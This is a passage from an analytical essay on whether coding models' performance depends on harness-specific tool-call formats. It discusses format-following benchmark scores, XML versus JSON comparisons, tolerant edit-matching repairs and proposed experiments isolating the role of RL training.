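To test the idea, the team varied the number of templates used in training while keeping the amount of data and the training settings the same. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose as templates were added. This is one of the few experiments that vary only notation in training, and it supports the view that more varied notation can improve a model even without new tasks. But an overall score doesn't show whether the model got better at unfamiliar notations or became more reliable in familiar ones.

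The team's benchmark for following formats addresses this more directly. It takes prompts and tool schemas from five real harnesses and checks whether the model's calls match the required format exactly. It doesn't check whether the model solves the task. These are some of the results:

| Model | Lowest of five harnesses | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.0% | 84.0% | 49.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 69.9% |
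| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 100.0% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 83.0% | 98.0% | 92.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% |

Qwen's own model does well, but the team used its in-house benchmarks to choose training data, so the test isn't independent. DeepSeek-V3.2 does slightly better without that advantage. GLM-4.7's scores of 0% and 100% suggest that it repeats one mistake in one format. A small change to the parser might fix this, so even a very low score here could have a trivial cause.

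The Qwen Team also ran two versions of Terminus 2 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, one with XML replies and one with JSON. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 51.7% in both, and Claude Opus 4.5 differed by about one task. Kimi K2.5 scored 10.6 points higher with JSON (49.4% against 38.8%), while GLM-4.7 scored 7.8 points higher with XML (44.9% against 37.1%). The better format therefore seems to depend on the model. But if a fifth of the 89 tasks changed outcome between versions, the 95% interval for each gap would be about ±9 points. With six models, the chance of at least one gap larger than that by luck would be roughly one in four.

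Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 36.2% with JSON and 34.2% with XML. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored between 70.6% and 71.3% in SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands, but on the multilingual version its scores in the same three harnesses ranged from 56.2% to 64.3%. Its training data included trajectories from all three. A model trained with many templates and several harnesses can therefore still show an 8-point gap between them.

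### Losses that a repair removes

When a change of format lowers a score, the next step is to try repairing the interface and rerun the test. Harness developers routinely make such repairs. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an edit tool that tries nine ways to match the model's old text to the file. It starts with an exact match, then ignores trailing spaces, indentation and wrongly escaped characters in turn, and eventually accepts text that is only partly similar. This lets many slightly wrong calls succeed, but a loose match could also change the wrong lines without an error message.

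Other repairs change the prompt or the model's output, such as Mavrin's added tool definition, strict mode for Opus 4.8, or the translator that SWE-Lego would need in OpenCode. If the score recovers after such a repair, the model already had the skill to do the task. The original failure may still be strong evidence about how the model was trained. For example, the successful repair of gpt-oss is not evidence that OpenAI didn't train it on `apply_patch`.

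Some edit formats still reduce accuracy after changes meant to make them easier to use. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) tested diffs that locate changes by line number, with a tolerant patch program that skipped the usual consistency checks. In a second version, the model also received the source code with every line numbered. Accuracy stayed far below that of writing the full code. The paper attributes this loss to a general difficulty with producing exact line numbers and offsets, so it doesn't point to narrow training.

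A loss would be most suspicious if it persisted after repairs for one model but not for others of similar strength. That would suggest the model depends on features of the harness other than notation, such as how results look or when reminders to run tests appear.

### Which part of training is responsible

A better test than any of these would change only arbitrary details. An evaluator could rename `old_text` and `new_text` to `before` and `after`, swap their order and reword the description without changing what the tool does. Neither version should be harder for a model to write. If a model did worse with the new version and comparable models didn't, the drop could not be explained by better design of one tool, a slow harness or uneven time limits. Bai and colleagues renamed tools in their RL experiment, but they also changed other components, so their scores don't isolate the effect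 of renaming.

Even a clean result from that test wouldn't show that RL was responsible. Public code and documentation contain many patches and tool calls, so a model can learn these formats in pretraining. The Qwen Team also trains on edits in search-and-replace and git formats, and on trajectories from six harnesses, in a stage between pretraining and SFT. The poor transfer from OpenHands to SWE-agent mentioned earlier arose at that stage, so a model can depend on a harness before any RL.

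Le and colleagues found similar evidence in a small model they trained. They compared how often it took actions such as searching, editing and testing, using a measure that is 0 for identical patterns and 1 bit for completely different ones. Switching harnesses changed the pattern by 0.17 to 0.35 bits, while RL changed it by at most 0.003 bits within a harness, so any habits the model had came mostly from earlier training. However, their RL was unusually weak, and the measure doesn't cover the format of the calls.

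The decisive test of Ronacher's hypothesis would compare Opus 4.8 before and after RL, using Pi's edit tool with strict mode off in both cases. Only Anthropic could run it. Outsiders could run a similar test on an open model such as Olmo 3, which has public checkpoints from before and after RL. They would train one copy further in a harness that discards unknown fields and another in a harness that rejects them.
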